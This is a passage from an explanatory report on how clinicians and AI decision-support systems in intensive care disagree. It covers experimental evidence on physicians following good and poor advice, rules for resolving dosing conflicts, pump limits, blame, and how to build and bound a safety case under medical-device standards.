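Physicians managed this partly by choosing treatments that the AI had not mentioned. For example, a physician might accept its advice on fluids but change the vasopressor. With good advice, the share of physicians who chose a neighbouring option instead of the recommended one fell to 21.3%, from 48.7% without advice. With poor advice, the share rose, but not significantly. The difference between these two changes was significant, which suggests that physicians adjusted poor advice in particular.

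Physicians sometimes chose treatments that the AI could not have recommended, because its options did not include conditional plans, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient does not respond. For a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a mean blood pressure of 61, physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation chose a conditional vasopressor plan 24 percentage points more often than physicians without advice. That estimate is rough, because only about 37 physicians treated each patient without advice.

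Seven physicians commented that the advice made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of these had seen a single recommendation. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". A possible explanation is that disagreeing with the AI helped these physicians even when its advice was worse than their own first idea.

This account calls for caution because Sivaraman and colleagues added the analysis of neighbouring options after they had collected the data. The analysis also rests on six patients, and the published averages imply that the single recommendation was good for only two of them. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a neighbouring option were far more likely to reach an optimal treatment than those who chose something further away. But this may be because, for these few patients, the panel's preferred treatment happened to be next to the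 one the AI recommended.

Physicians also moved towards the exact treatment the AI recommended about as readily when the recommendation was poor as when it was good, and they did not reliably recognise bad advice.

### Counting only acceptance and override

A hospital that recorded these decisions as acceptances and overrides would misjudge the AI's effect. Physicians who saw one recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, so the log would show 73.2% overrides. An analyst might then assume that accepted decisions are as good as the advice and that overridden ones are as good as a physician's unaided choice:

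0.268 × 31.8% + 0.732 × 47.1% = 43.0%

This calculation predicts that physicians would do worse with the advice than the 47.1% they achieved alone, but they reached 56.3%. Part of the gap may be chance, and physicians may have accepted the recommendation more often when it was right. The calculation also assumes that advice has no effect on physicians who reject it, which the experiment gives good reason to doubt.

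The influence can also be harmful. Suppose the clinician in the noradrenaline case intends to order 0.10, sees the recommendation of 0.30 and orders 0.25. The log records an override, and the patient counts as protected in a fault tree with the event "the clinician accepts the recommendation", although his dose has risen from 0.20 to 0.25. An analyst could add a third branch for orders that move towards the recommendation without reaching it, and check whether the final dose is hazardous.

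Classifying advice as accepted or overridden is even less useful when the software lists treatments to avoid, because such a list contains nothing to accept. When a list included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The orders of physicians who avoided it because of the list would look like ordinary independent decisions, with no override on record and no sign that the software had steered them away from a better choice.

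### Fatigue, repeated use and patient outcomes

The physicians in London worked for about 45 minutes in total, with no time limit and no other patients to look after. The American physicians chose when to take part and spent a median of 106 seconds per case. Neither study included anyone at the end of a night shift. Tired physicians may check advice less carefully, so the 83% could be too high for a real ward even if the unsafe doses were just as extreme.

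Six recommendations are also too few for habits to form. A third of the recommendations in London were unsafe, which gave physicians reason to stay alert. If a system were wrong once in 50 recommendations, a physician might see several weeks of sound advice before the first dangerous dose. By then she might be less alert, but she might also have learned which patients the system handles badly. The studies can't show which effect would be stronger. They also didn't follow any patient from one decision to the next, so physicians never saw blood pressure respond to a dose and could not correct an early mistake.

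Physicians in intensive care usually set a target blood pressure rather than an hourly dose of noradrenaline, and the nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. If software recommended doses directly to the nurse, the nurse would be the first person able to stop an unsafe one. Neither study tested how often nurses would do so.

Both experiments scored decisions against specialists' opinions because the patients were a mannequin and six written cases. Decisions that score better by that standard may not help real patients. Festor and colleagues cite a randomised trial of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury, which found possible harm in some settings. The alert system had performed well on past records, according to the 2025 report.

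## Rules for settling a conflict at the bedside

The physicians in London only had to say whether they would stop a machine from giving a dose. On a ward, staff also need to know which dose the pump should deliver next, and for how long. A rule that settles this is a safety control, so an analyst can ask what triggers it, who must act, what the patient receives in the meantime and how the rule can fail.

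| Rule | Trigger | Who acts | Dose in the meantime | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician always prevails | Her order contradicts the recommendation | The clinician | Her dose, at once | She is wrong, or the pump goes back to the software's dose |
| The clinician must give a reason | Her order contradicts the recommendation | The clinician, in writing | The present dose until she has entered a reason | She accepts bad advice to avoid the form, or nobody checks her reason |
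| A second clinician decides | Her order contradicts the recommendation | A colleague | The present dose | No colleague is free, or the colleague trusts the same false reading |
| The system blocks doses outside fixed limits | Someone requests a dose beyond a limit | The pump | The last permitted dose | The patient needs a blocked dose, or both disputed doses are within the limits |
| Treatment stays at a safe default | Her order contradicts the recommendation | Whoever has to settle the conflict | The default dose | The default is wrong for this patient, or nobody settles the conflict |

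### Two patients with the same readings

In the noradrenaline case, the software would raise the dose from 0.20 to 0.30 because the monitor shows 55 mmHg, and the clinician would lower it to 0.10 because the cuff shows 75. The cuff reading is correct for this patient, but another patient could have the same two readings and a true pressure of 55. Nobody at the bedside knows yet which reading is correct, so a rule has to work in both cases.

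| Rule | Dose | If the true pressure is 75 | If the true pressure is 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician prevails | 0.10 | Moves the right way | Moves the wrong way |
| Clinician gives a reason | 0.10 after a short delay | Moves the right way | Moves the wrong way |
| Second clinician decides | 0.20 until the colleague decides | Too high during the wait | Too low during the wait |
| Fixed limits of 0.05 and 0.50 | 0.10 and 0.30 are both allowed | Conflict remains | Conflict remains |
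| Default is the present dose | 0.20 | Too high | Too low |

None of the five rules works well for both patients. Re-levelling the transducer would distinguish the two, so a good rule should prompt someone to do that quickly.

### The clinician's last word

Kempt and colleagues argue that the physician should make the final decision but should give reasons when she rejects the software's diagnosis. They are most concerned with conflicts in which neither side has made an identifiable mistake, like the one over early breast cancer described earlier, because a rule of following the side that is free of error can't settle them.

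Their argument has three steps. First, a conflict is a meaningful disagreement only if the physician can see how the evidence might support the software's result. If she can't, she has no reason to argue with it. Second, someone has to settle the conflict, and whoever does should be able to take responsibility for the outcome. Software can't, so the physician decides, and she has what they call the "prerogative to be wrong". Third, she must still consider the evidence. Rejecting a reasonable suggestion without a reason is as bad as dismissing a colleague's second opinion without one.

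The second step establishes who should answer for the decision, not who is more likely to be right. The paper is also inconsistent about the third step. It claims in its conclusion to avoid shifting the burden of justification towards physicians, but concedes in its argument that it does so, on ethical grounds.

In the noradrenaline case, the clinician can easily give the reason that the cuff shows 75. She could give the same reason if the true pressure were 55, so the requirement doesn't separate good overrides from bad ones. The stated reason does identify the disputed reading, so a nurse knows what to check. Kempt and colleagues were writing about diagnosis, where writing down a reason takes little time. For a drug that staff adjust many times a day, the same requirement could take up a lot of time.

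### A second clinician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, propose that a physician consult another physician if the machine's diagnosis differs from hers. They foresee that some physicians will look at the machine's diagnosis first and fit their own to it, so that no disagreement appears. They expect professional ethics, and software that responds only to a diagnosis the physician has already made, can prevent this.

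Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have. The second physician might also propose a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves the clot. The two physicians could then discuss their reasons with each other, but they would still disagree with the software.

Another weakness is that only disagreement triggers a second opinion. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, answer Kempt and Nagel by arguing for a symmetrical burden of proof, in which agreement with the machine needs justification too. If the clinician in the noradrenaline case reads only the monitor, she and the software both raise the dose, so she doesn't call a colleague. A hospital could partly correct for this by having a second clinician review a random sample of cases in which clinician and software agree.

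A colleague who sees only the same two readings may not help much either. Under the assumptions of the earlier Bayes example, she would also put the chance that the monitor is wrong at 64%. She improves the decision if she adds new information, for instance by re-levelling the transducer, but the bedside nurse could probably do that sooner.

### Soft limits and hard limits

On an infusion pump, a soft limit triggers a warning that the user can override, while a hard limit can't be exceeded. In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people about an imagined insulin pump for a diabetic patient with sepsis. The interviewees were 13 staff and four former patients of one English hospital, five technology developers and four regulators.

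In the automated version of the scenario, barcodes replace manual checks of about 70 pieces of information, and the pump selects its own soft and hard limits without a person's final confirmation. In the autonomous version, the pump also measures blood sugar continuously and adjusts the insulin within preset limits.

Limits that the pump sets are a weak safeguard, because if the patient's record contains the wrong weight, the pump could set both the dose and the limits too high. A hospital could avoid this common-cause failure by having a pharmacist set the limits from a separate weight measurement.

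The limits in the noradrenaline example, 0.05 and 0.50, would block some of the extreme doses from the London experiment but would have no effect on a dispute between 0.10 and 0.30. Tighter limits of 0.15 and 0.25 would block both disputed doses, one of which the patient may need.

A limit on the size of each change is more useful. If the dose can change by only 0.05 every five minutes, there is time for a level check after either side's first step. The limit would also restrain software like the AI Clinician. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warn that it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor doses because it ignores the patient's earlier states. But a patient whose pressure is collapsing may need a large increase at once, so the clinician, but not the software, could be allowed to override the limit.

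Sujan and colleagues interviewed a member of staff who asked when the pump should signal that something is wrong. Suppose the insulin plan goes up to 4 ml an hour, and the patient's blood sugar is still very high after 15 minutes at that rate. Should the pump go to 6, 8 or 12? A hard limit at 4 prevents the increase, but somebody still has to find out why the insulin isn't working. The pump therefore also needs a rule for calling someone when the patient doesn't respond to the insulin.

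This rule wouldn't detect the misplaced transducer. The reading stays 20 mmHg below the true pressure as both rise, so the patient would appear to respond normally. A pump aiming for 65 would stop raising the dose when the true pressure reached 85.

### When waiting is the hazard

No default dose is safe for both a patient at 75 and one at 55. Keeping the dose at 0.20 gives the first patient too much of the drug and the second too little. A default of 0.10 or 0.30 would suit one patient but be worse than 0.20 for the other. Stopping the infusion could be even more dangerous, because noradrenaline wears off within minutes.

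The least harmful choice depends on how quickly harm grows with the size of the error. Suppose the patient needs 0.10 if his pressure is really 75 and 0.30 if it is really 55, and the clinician thinks there is a 64% chance that it is 75. Suppose also that an error of 0.10 causes one unit of harm a minute. An error of 0.20 then causes two units a minute if harm is proportional to the error, or four if doubling the error quadruples the harm.

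| Dose during the check | Expected harm per minute, proportional | Expected harm per minute, quadrupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 | 0.36 × 4 = 1.44 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 | 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 |

If harm is proportional to the dosing error, she should lower the dose immediately and check the transducer afterwards. If harm quadruples when the error doubles, she should keep the present dose while she checks. This is the best choice as long as her probability is between 25% and 75%. The units are invented, and real harm may not be the same in both directions, but a hospital that makes "hold the dose" its default is still assuming something about how harm grows with the error.

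Harm also accumulates with time. At the present dose, a two-minute level check adds two units of harm, while waiting half an hour for a colleague adds 30. A default therefore needs a time limit and a named person who must make the decision once the limit is reached.

### Handover between pump and clinician

When software controls a pump, settling a conflict usually means handing control to a person. The guidance *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, describes clinicians as both users and supervisors of an autonomous pump. They must recognise when it is failing or operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

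In the guidance's example, an insulin pump follows a sliding scale, a table that sets the insulin rate according to blood sugar. The pump calculates a 70% chance that the patient should move to another scale and a 30% chance that the patient should stay on the current one. It then starts the change and displays an "uncertainty marker" to alert the clinician.

The pump therefore acts before the clinician has responded. That may be reasonable for insulin if a nurse has time to intervene before the patient's blood sugar falls too far. Noradrenaline works much faster, so the patient could already have received the wrong dose by the time anyone noticed the marker. If the 70% is accurate, the pump will be right in seven out of ten of these alerts, and nurses could learn to ignore them. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one intensive-care professional can be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms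 in a shift.

Clinicians in the interviews wanted a manual override and continuous information about what the pump was doing. For noradrenaline, the clinician's setting should hold until she releases it. One nurse pointed out that she checks the pumps while she assesses the patient, so automation would save her only seconds. It could also give her one less occasion to look at the patient, so she would know less about him when she had to take over.

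*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, from the University of York's infusion pump project discussed earlier, recommends that developers design for handover. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.6 Handling change during operation* advises hospitals to rehearse hazard scenarios, first in simulation and then in dry runs on the ward, to check whether staff can follow the procedure. If a handover leads to an incident or near miss, the hospital should review it and reconsider its safety case.

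A rehearsal for the noradrenaline pump could start with a lowered bed and a false reading. Observers would record how long staff took to notice the conflict, take control and re-level the transducer. If this usually took six minutes, a default that was tolerable for only three minutes would be inadequate.

### What a disagreement can reveal

Pozzi and colleagues argue that clinicians shouldn't always resolve a disagreement by deciding whose opinion should prevail. A disagreement can lead a physician to suspend her judgement, repeat a test, look for more evidence or adjust a dose. Kempt and colleagues hold a similar view and quote the philosopher John Dewey, who called conflict "the gadfly of thought".

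The noradrenaline case supports them. The disagreement is the only sign that the transducer is in the wrong place. If the clinician simply overrides the software, this patient gets a better dose, but the transducer stays where it is and may mislead the next nurse. Giving the software priority would leave it there too.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements is undesirable, because the sources of disagreement vary so much and both sides may be wrong or partly right. This is persuasive for the choice of treatment, but a pump has to deliver some dose while staff decide, so they need a protocol for at least the next few minutes. It can set the dose, the checks to make and the time limit without settling who is right.

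### Giving priority to the more accurate party

Some philosophers think the clinician should defer to software that is more accurate than she is. Pozzi and colleagues discuss two versions of this view. Bjerring and Busch hold that a practitioner has an epistemic obligation to follow a superior system, but worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens consider deference reasonable when the software's developers have trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts.

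There is a simple mathematical argument for this. When the clinician and the software are both right or both wrong, the case counts equally towards each one's accuracy. Any difference in accuracy on the same patients must therefore come from their disagreements. Here is an invented example with two possible treatments:

| 1,000 patients | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 860 | 40 |
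| Clinician wrong | 60 | 40 |

The system is right for 920 patients and the clinician for 900. They disagree on 100 patients, and the system is right for 60 of them. If the clinician always prevailed, 20 more patients would get the wrong treatment than if the system always prevailed.

But a rule that distinguishes between kinds of conflict can do better than either. Suppose that a cuff reading contradicts the monitor in 30 of the 100 conflicts, and that the clinician is right in 25 of these. She is then right in 15 of the other 70. If she prevails when the cuff contradicts the monitor and the system prevails otherwise, 940 patients get the right treatment (860 + 25 + 55).

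To justify giving either clinicians or the AI priority, a hospital would need to compare them on the same patients, with the information each has on the ward. A test that gave both only the monitor reading would hide the benefit of the cuff. Clinicians would have to record their decisions before seeing the AI's advice. The hospital would also need results for each kind of conflict and an estimate of the harm each kind of error does.

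The comparison would also need many patients. If 1,000 patients produced 100 conflicts and the system was right in 60 of them, its true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which would barely show that it is right more often than the clinicians. The hospital might have to repeat the comparison after a software update.

The comparison also requires a known right answer. A carefully levelled transducer can provide one for blood pressure, but there is no equivalent for the best dose in sepsis. Pozzi and colleagues add that published claims of superhuman accuracy are often inflated, and that a treatment decision depends on the patient's values as well as the diagnosis.

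Kempt and colleagues criticise a more personal form of priority, in which software offers a diagnosis only when its confidence is well above the individual physician's success rate. They fear that scoring physicians this way would make them reluctant to suggest rare diseases, because a wrong suggestion would have worse consequences for them.

### Who takes the blame

According to Habli and colleagues, many philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they control it and sufficiently understand it. A clinician who decides whether to follow a recommendation meets both conditions for that final choice. But she doesn't control how the software reached the recommendation, and often can't find out how it did.

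If the clinician works out her own opinion every time, the system adds little, but if she accepts its advice blindly, she has even less control and understanding. This dilemma is real but overstated, because she can also check selected inputs. In the noradrenaline case, she can find out whether the transducer is level without understanding the algorithm.

Blame can still distort the clinician's decision. Suppose she thinks there is a 64% chance that overriding the AI and lowering the dose is right. If she expects twice as much blame for a mistaken override as for following bad advice, her expected blame is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 for overriding and 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 for accepting, so she can reduce it by accepting a dose she thinks is probably wrong.

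That expectation may be realistic. Lawton and colleagues cite research in which jurors considered it more reasonable for clinicians to accept AI advice than to reject it, even when the advice was non-standard. Kempt and colleagues suggest that a physician deserves less blame for a wrong diagnosis if the software agreed with her. This is plausible as a moral judgement, but it gives physicians a reason to let the software give its diagnosis first, which Kempt and colleagues warn against in the same paper.

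Lawton and colleagues want regulators and hospitals to state explicitly that clinicians need not defer to an AI system's recommendations. They also want hospitals to consider not buying systems that make recommendations unless product liability or the contract covers some of the loss when a recommendation harms a patient. Telling clinicians that they need not defer would make both correct and mistaken overrides easier.

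### Patients' reactions

Lawton and colleagues ran their simulated consultations as part of Shared CAIRE, a project that the MPS Foundation funded to study how decision support affects clinicians. Five patient representatives helped develop the scenarios, and 21 clinicians each worked through three. The researchers wrote the AI's output themselves. It matched clinical guidance in some scenarios, and in others it contradicted the guidance or oversimplified an ambiguous case.

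The panel reacted badly to the idea of a clinician and an AI disagreeing. One member said, "I'm going to lose confidence all round." Several clinicians were also unsettled when they disagreed with the tool, and one reported second-guessing herself "quite a lot". In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, 54% had said they would be confident about ignoring AI advice they disagreed with, but doctors may find this harder in practice than they expect.

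Pressure from the tool isn't always harmful. One diabetes specialist felt pushed towards starting insulin and said that without the AI they would probably have continued with lifestyle changes. The AI's suggestion agreed with clinical guidance in that scenario, although Lawton and colleagues present the specialist's response as a sign of undue deference.

The evidence about patients is limited. Five people commented on imagined consultations, and their own treatment wasn't at stake. The actors' questionnaires don't make up for this, because in 41 of 53 consultations the clinician never told the actor about the AI. Most of the actors didn't mind. The study also didn't compare patients who learned of a disagreement between the clinician and the AI with similar patients who learned of an agreement, so it can't show how much a disagreement lowers patients' confidence.

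One obstetrics clinician chose not to mention a recommendation for a vaginal birth because it contradicted her own assessment. Lawton and colleagues would generally let the clinician decide whether to disclose such a conflict. Silence may preserve the patient's confidence, but it also keeps the patient from asking why the two assessments differ. In intensive care, relatives may notice that staff are delaying a dose change. The clinician could truthfully tell them that two blood-pressure readings differ and that the team is checking the equipment.

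## What a safety analysis can certify

Once a hospital has analysed the hazards of the noradrenaline system, tested the software and agreed on a rule for conflicts, it will want to know how safe it can claim the system is. "Safe" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
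| Every hazard the analysts identified has a control | A record linking each hazard to its controls, and tests of those controls | FMEA, SHARD or STPA, plus checks on the ward |
| The software meets its safety requirements | Results on patient records that the developers did not use for training | AMLAS and ordinary software testing |
| The clinician and the software together cause harm less often than a stated rate | Counts of cases and harmful outcomes under real working conditions | Simulations for a first estimate, then monitoring in use |
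| Patients do better with the system than without it | Outcomes of similar patients treated with and without it | Randomised trials |

The first claim can be true even if the controls don't work. A sign with instructions to re-level the transducer counts as a control even if every nurse ignores it. Habli and colleagues have analysts rate each risk before and after the controls, using the NHS-based toolset described earlier. The second rating is only a prediction until someone tests the control on the ward.

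The third and fourth claims are also separate. Software that always repeated the clinician's last order would add no wrong doses of its own, but it wouldn't help anyone. Conversely, a system could lower overall mortality and still occasionally kill a patient who would have lived without it.

Testing the fourth claim requires a large study. Suppose 30% of patients with septic shock die under usual care and the system reduces this to 28%. A trial would need about 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the researchers randomised whole wards instead of individual patients.

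### From hazards to software requirements

AMLAS, the method behind the 2022 assessment of the AI Clinician, mainly supplies evidence for the second claim. Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi and others published its guidance in 2021. It has six stages, which could look like this for the noradrenaline system:

1. Scoping: the analysts take the hazard "too much noradrenaline" and decide how much of its prevention depends on the software.
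2. Requirements: they write something testable, such as "recommends an increase for at most 1% of patients whose true pressure is 75 or more".
3. Data: they collect suitable patient records, including some with misplaced transducers, and document the gaps.
4. Learning: the developers train the model and record the reasons for their design choices.
5. Verification: testers try the model on records that the developers did not use.
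6. Deployment: the team connects the software to the ward's equipment and checks that it still meets the requirements there.

Each stage adds an argument and evidence to the safety case, so a reviewer can trace a failed test back to the hazard it concerns.

Festor and colleagues concentrated on the requirements and on retraining the model. They relied on the original 2018 paper for data management, postponed field testing, and described their approach as "necessary but not sufficient by itself". Such an assessment can miss an error like the one in the noradrenaline case. If the patient records contain a false reading of 55 mmHg, testers who treat it as the true pressure will count a recommendation to raise the dose as correct. To catch this error, they need some records in which a nurse levelled the transducer just before the reading.

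Hagiwara and colleagues compare how explicitly methods address interaction between people and AI. They rate AMLAS "minimal", HAZOP and SHARD "moderate" and STPA "explicit". The ratings are their own judgement, and they chose STPA for their study. AMLAS is a method for machine-learning components, so its low rating reflects its purpose more than a defect.

However, a hospital can't assess only the software component. Habli and colleagues argue in their article on accountability that nobody can assure an advisory system in isolation, because the system "now includes the clinician". A favourable AMLAS assessment could be correct about the software and still not show how often clinicians will accept its mistakes.

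### A safety case for the noradrenaline system

A short safety case for the advisory version could begin like this:

- Claim: fewer than 1 in 1,000 recommendations lead to serious harm, whether or not the clinician agrees with them.
- Context: adults with septic shock in one intensive care unit, which uses version 1 of the software. Every patient has an arterial line and a cuff.
- Assumptions: nurses re-level the transducer after every bed movement, the target pressure stays the same, and clinicians check recommendations as carefully as they did during the evaluation.

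The argument for the claim has five steps. The last column shows which steps no longer hold if the clinician and the software don't fail independently, or if nobody can observe the patient's true state.

| Step | Evidence | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every identified cause of a wrong dose has a working control | STPA results and random checks of transducer height | Neither assumption |
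| 2. The software recommends a change in the right direction | Tests on recorded patients | Observability |
| 3. The clinician stops most of the software's errors | The software's error rate multiplied by the clinician's usual one | Independence |
| 4. Conflicts rarely lead to serious harm | 3,000 reviewed conflicts with no serious harm | Observability |
| 5. Agreement rarely leads to serious harm | 3,000 reviewed agreements with no serious harm | Observability |

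Step 2 fails if the recorded pressures are wrong. The tests then support only the claim that the software responds correctly to the readings it receives.

Step 3 fails if the clinician tends to misjudge the same patients as the software. In the earlier example, 0.5% of recommendations led to an unsafe action if the two failed independently, and about 2.5% did with a correlation of 0.3. Serious harm would stay below 1 in 1,000 recommendations only if it followed fewer than 1 in 5 unsafe actions in the independent case, or fewer than 1 in 25 in the correlated case. The hospital can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often clinicians accept the software's actual errors.

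Steps 4 and 5 count outcomes directly, so they don't need the multiplication. They require reviewers to recognise harm, which is difficult in septic shock. Step 5 covers the mistakes that the clinician and the software both make.

Writing down the assumptions is useful even when the evidence for them is weak. For example, if a written assumption is that nurses re-level the transducer after every bed movement, a ward manager can say whether they do.

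### What 3,000 conflicts can show

If reviewers find no serious harm in n conflicts, the true rate may still be above zero. Let p be the true rate. If the conflicts are independent of each other, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conflicts end in serious harm, the hospital needs about 3,000 conflicts without serious harm. The London mannequin experiment had 76 trials with unsafe recommendations. Even if physicians had stopped every one, the upper bound on the share they would let through would have been about 4%.

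One harmful outcome raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If one of the 3,000 conflicts ends in serious harm, the hospital can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6 in 1,000. The original claim may still be true, since the observed rate is 1 in 3,000, but the evidence no longer supports it. To support it again, the hospital would have to review about 1,700 more conflicts without finding a second case.

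Missed harm has a similar effect. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful outcomes, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the hospital needs 6,000 conflicts instead of 3,000. A unit with two conflicts a day would take more than four years to collect 3,000 and more than eight to collect 6,000.

The calculation also assumes that each conflict provides new information. Suppose the 3,000 conflicts come from 30 physicians with 100 each. A physician who checks the transducer before overriding the software will probably do so most of the time, so her hundredth conflict tells reviewers much less than her first. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect:

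design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of cases per physician, and r measures how alike one physician's outcomes are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different physicians) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The 3,000 conflicts then count as about 500 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The hospital can't estimate r from data with no harmful outcomes, because every physician's results are the same. It has to use a figure from another study or assume one.

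Suppose the danger comes entirely from a habit that some physicians have, such as never checking the transducer. If none of the 30 physicians has the habit, up to about 10% of all physicians still might (3/30). Adding more physicians would lower this figure, but adding more conflicts from the same 30 would not.

Conflicts over the same patient can also share a cause. If a transducer hangs too high for six hours and the software repeats its recommendation every hour, reviewers should count the six conflicts in the log as one.

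### Software updates and new hospitals

The bound applies to the software version, staff and equipment that produced the data. After an update, the developer could run the new version on the 3,000 old conflicts and compare its recommendations with the original ones. Suppose 98% match. The earlier evidence arguably still applies to those cases, but nobody has observed how clinicians and patients fare with the changed recommendations in the other 2%. If all of those led to serious harm, the overall rate would be about 2.1%, or 21 times the limit.

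The hospital could then concentrate on the changed recommendations. If it reviews 300 conflicts over them and finds no serious harm, the rate of serious harm in such conflicts is at most about 1%. Because they make up only 2% of all conflicts, they add 0.02 percentage points to the overall bound, raising it to 0.12%. That is slightly above the limit, and the confidence is only about 90%, because two 95% bounds both have to hold. Still, collecting 300 conflicts over the changed recommendations is far easier than collecting another 3,000 conflicts.

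This shortcut assumes that clinicians respond to the new version as they did to the old one. A redesigned screen could make them trust the system more without changing any recommendation, and the comparison on old cases wouldn't detect that.

A second hospital can use the same software and still have a different rate of harm. If the first hospital tapes transducers to patients' chests and the second hangs them on poles, lowering the bed will cause false readings only in the second. Its nurses may also have more patients each, leaving less time for cuff readings. The first hospital's results are a good reason to try the system elsewhere, but the second hospital needs its own evidence for steps 3 to 5.

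### Why nobody can prove a hazard list complete

Step 1 of the safety case covers only the causes the analysts identified. To prove they had found every cause, they would need a complete list of everything that can happen on the ward, and no such list exists.

An STPA can be complete in the limited sense that the analyst considered all four ways each control action in the diagram can go wrong, which a reviewer can check. But the diagram may leave out someone who affects the treatment, such as a physiotherapist who lowers the bed. The number of contexts also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether someone has moved the bed or whether it is a night shift, produce 1,024 contexts for each control action, and an eleventh condition that nobody thought of would double that number.

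A hospital could estimate how many hazards its analysis has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's hazards, so it may have found about two-thirds of all hazards, for a total of about 30. The teams found 25 between them, which leaves about 5 missing. This assumes that the teams miss hazards independently. If both learned the same method from the same teacher, they will tend to overlook the same hazards, and the true number missing will be higher.

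Leveson, Thomas and colleagues accept in *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)* that a hazard analysis "will not always be perfect". They propose that after an injury, investigators find out where the analysis went wrong, or which change in the hospital made it out of date. Investigators should then correct the method as well as the analysis itself, so that the next analysis doesn't have the same gap.

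A structured search is better than an informal discussion of what might go wrong, in part because it leaves a record that investigators can check. If a patient gets too much noradrenaline because someone lowered the bed, investigators can look up the pressure reading in the SHARD table. They may find that the team never considered a false reading, or that it did but chose a control that didn't work, and each finding calls for a different correction.

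The advantage depends on how well analysts write their records. Habli and colleagues' pilot of the hazard-analysis toolset cites their review of English health IT, which found that hazards and controls were "rarely specific to the system and the clinical environment". A reviewer can learn little from an entry like "wrong dose; control: staff training".

Leveson and colleagues also expect hazard analysis to prevent many injuries and point to demonstrations in radiotherapy, anaesthesia and other areas of medicine. These demonstrations can show that a method finds hazards. To learn whether it prevents injuries, researchers would have to compare hospitals that use it with hospitals that don't.

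### Monitoring after deployment

Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case written once, before deployment, can't keep up with changes in clinical practice. The software may cause some of these changes itself, undermining the assumptions in its safety case.

Suppose that in the earlier example with 1,000 monitor readings of 55 mmHg, clinicians come to trust the software and take cuff readings for only 60% of patients instead of all of them:

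| Per 1,000 monitor readings of 55 | Cuff reading for every patient | Cuff reading for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 125 | 75 |
| Mistaken overrides | 45 | 27 |
| False readings that nobody notices | 20 | 52 |

Conflicts and mistaken overrides both fall by 40%, but the number of patients who get a higher dose because of an unnoticed false reading more than doubles.

The hospital should therefore monitor the assumptions in its safety case as well as the conflicts. Staff could also count how often clinicians take cuff readings, in addition to the random transducer checks and reviews of agreements suggested earlier. The safety case should state in advance which results would count as warnings. For example, if more than 5% of transducers are at the wrong height, the software could stop recommending higher doses until a nurse confirms the transducer's height.

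Somebody also has to act on the results. Leveson and colleagues recommend that one person have overall responsibility for safety and report directly to the head of the organisation. They also want hospitals to keep a record of known hazards and what staff have done about each. The outdated alert rules at the VA show what can happen when everyone assumes someone else is responsible.

### Standards and law in October 2026

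Four sets of rules are relevant to a system like this one, and none of them treats conflicts between clinicians and software as a separate subject for analysis. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The NHS in England has DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. In the United States, the FDA has guidance on decision support. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight.

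| Rules | Analysis of conflicts | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Only as part of a general risk analysis | No specific requirement |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Only as part of a general risk analysis | No specific requirement |
| FDA guidance | Not required | Software escapes device regulation only if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations |
| EU AI Act | Article 14 does not require it; Article 9 requires a general risk analysis | Article 14 requires it for high-risk systems |

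ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep collecting information after the device is on the market. The analysis must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could include clinicians accepting every recommendation without reading it. The standard leaves the method of analysis and the acceptable level of risk largely to the manufacturer. Hagiwara and colleagues argue that it concentrates on risks that lead directly to patient harm and doesn't fully capture risks that arise between clinicians and AI. A careful manufacturer could include conflicts anyway, but one that never considered them might also conform. Conformity shows that the manufacturer followed a process, not how often patients are harmed on any particular ward.

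The NHS standards come closer to what the noradrenaline system needs because they cover both the manufacturer and the hospital. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents throughout development. Under NHS guidance, a manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971 must still follow DCB0129 where it applies.

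Sources differ on the legal force of the two standards. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required". The national review explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the present versions, which is a weaker duty. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

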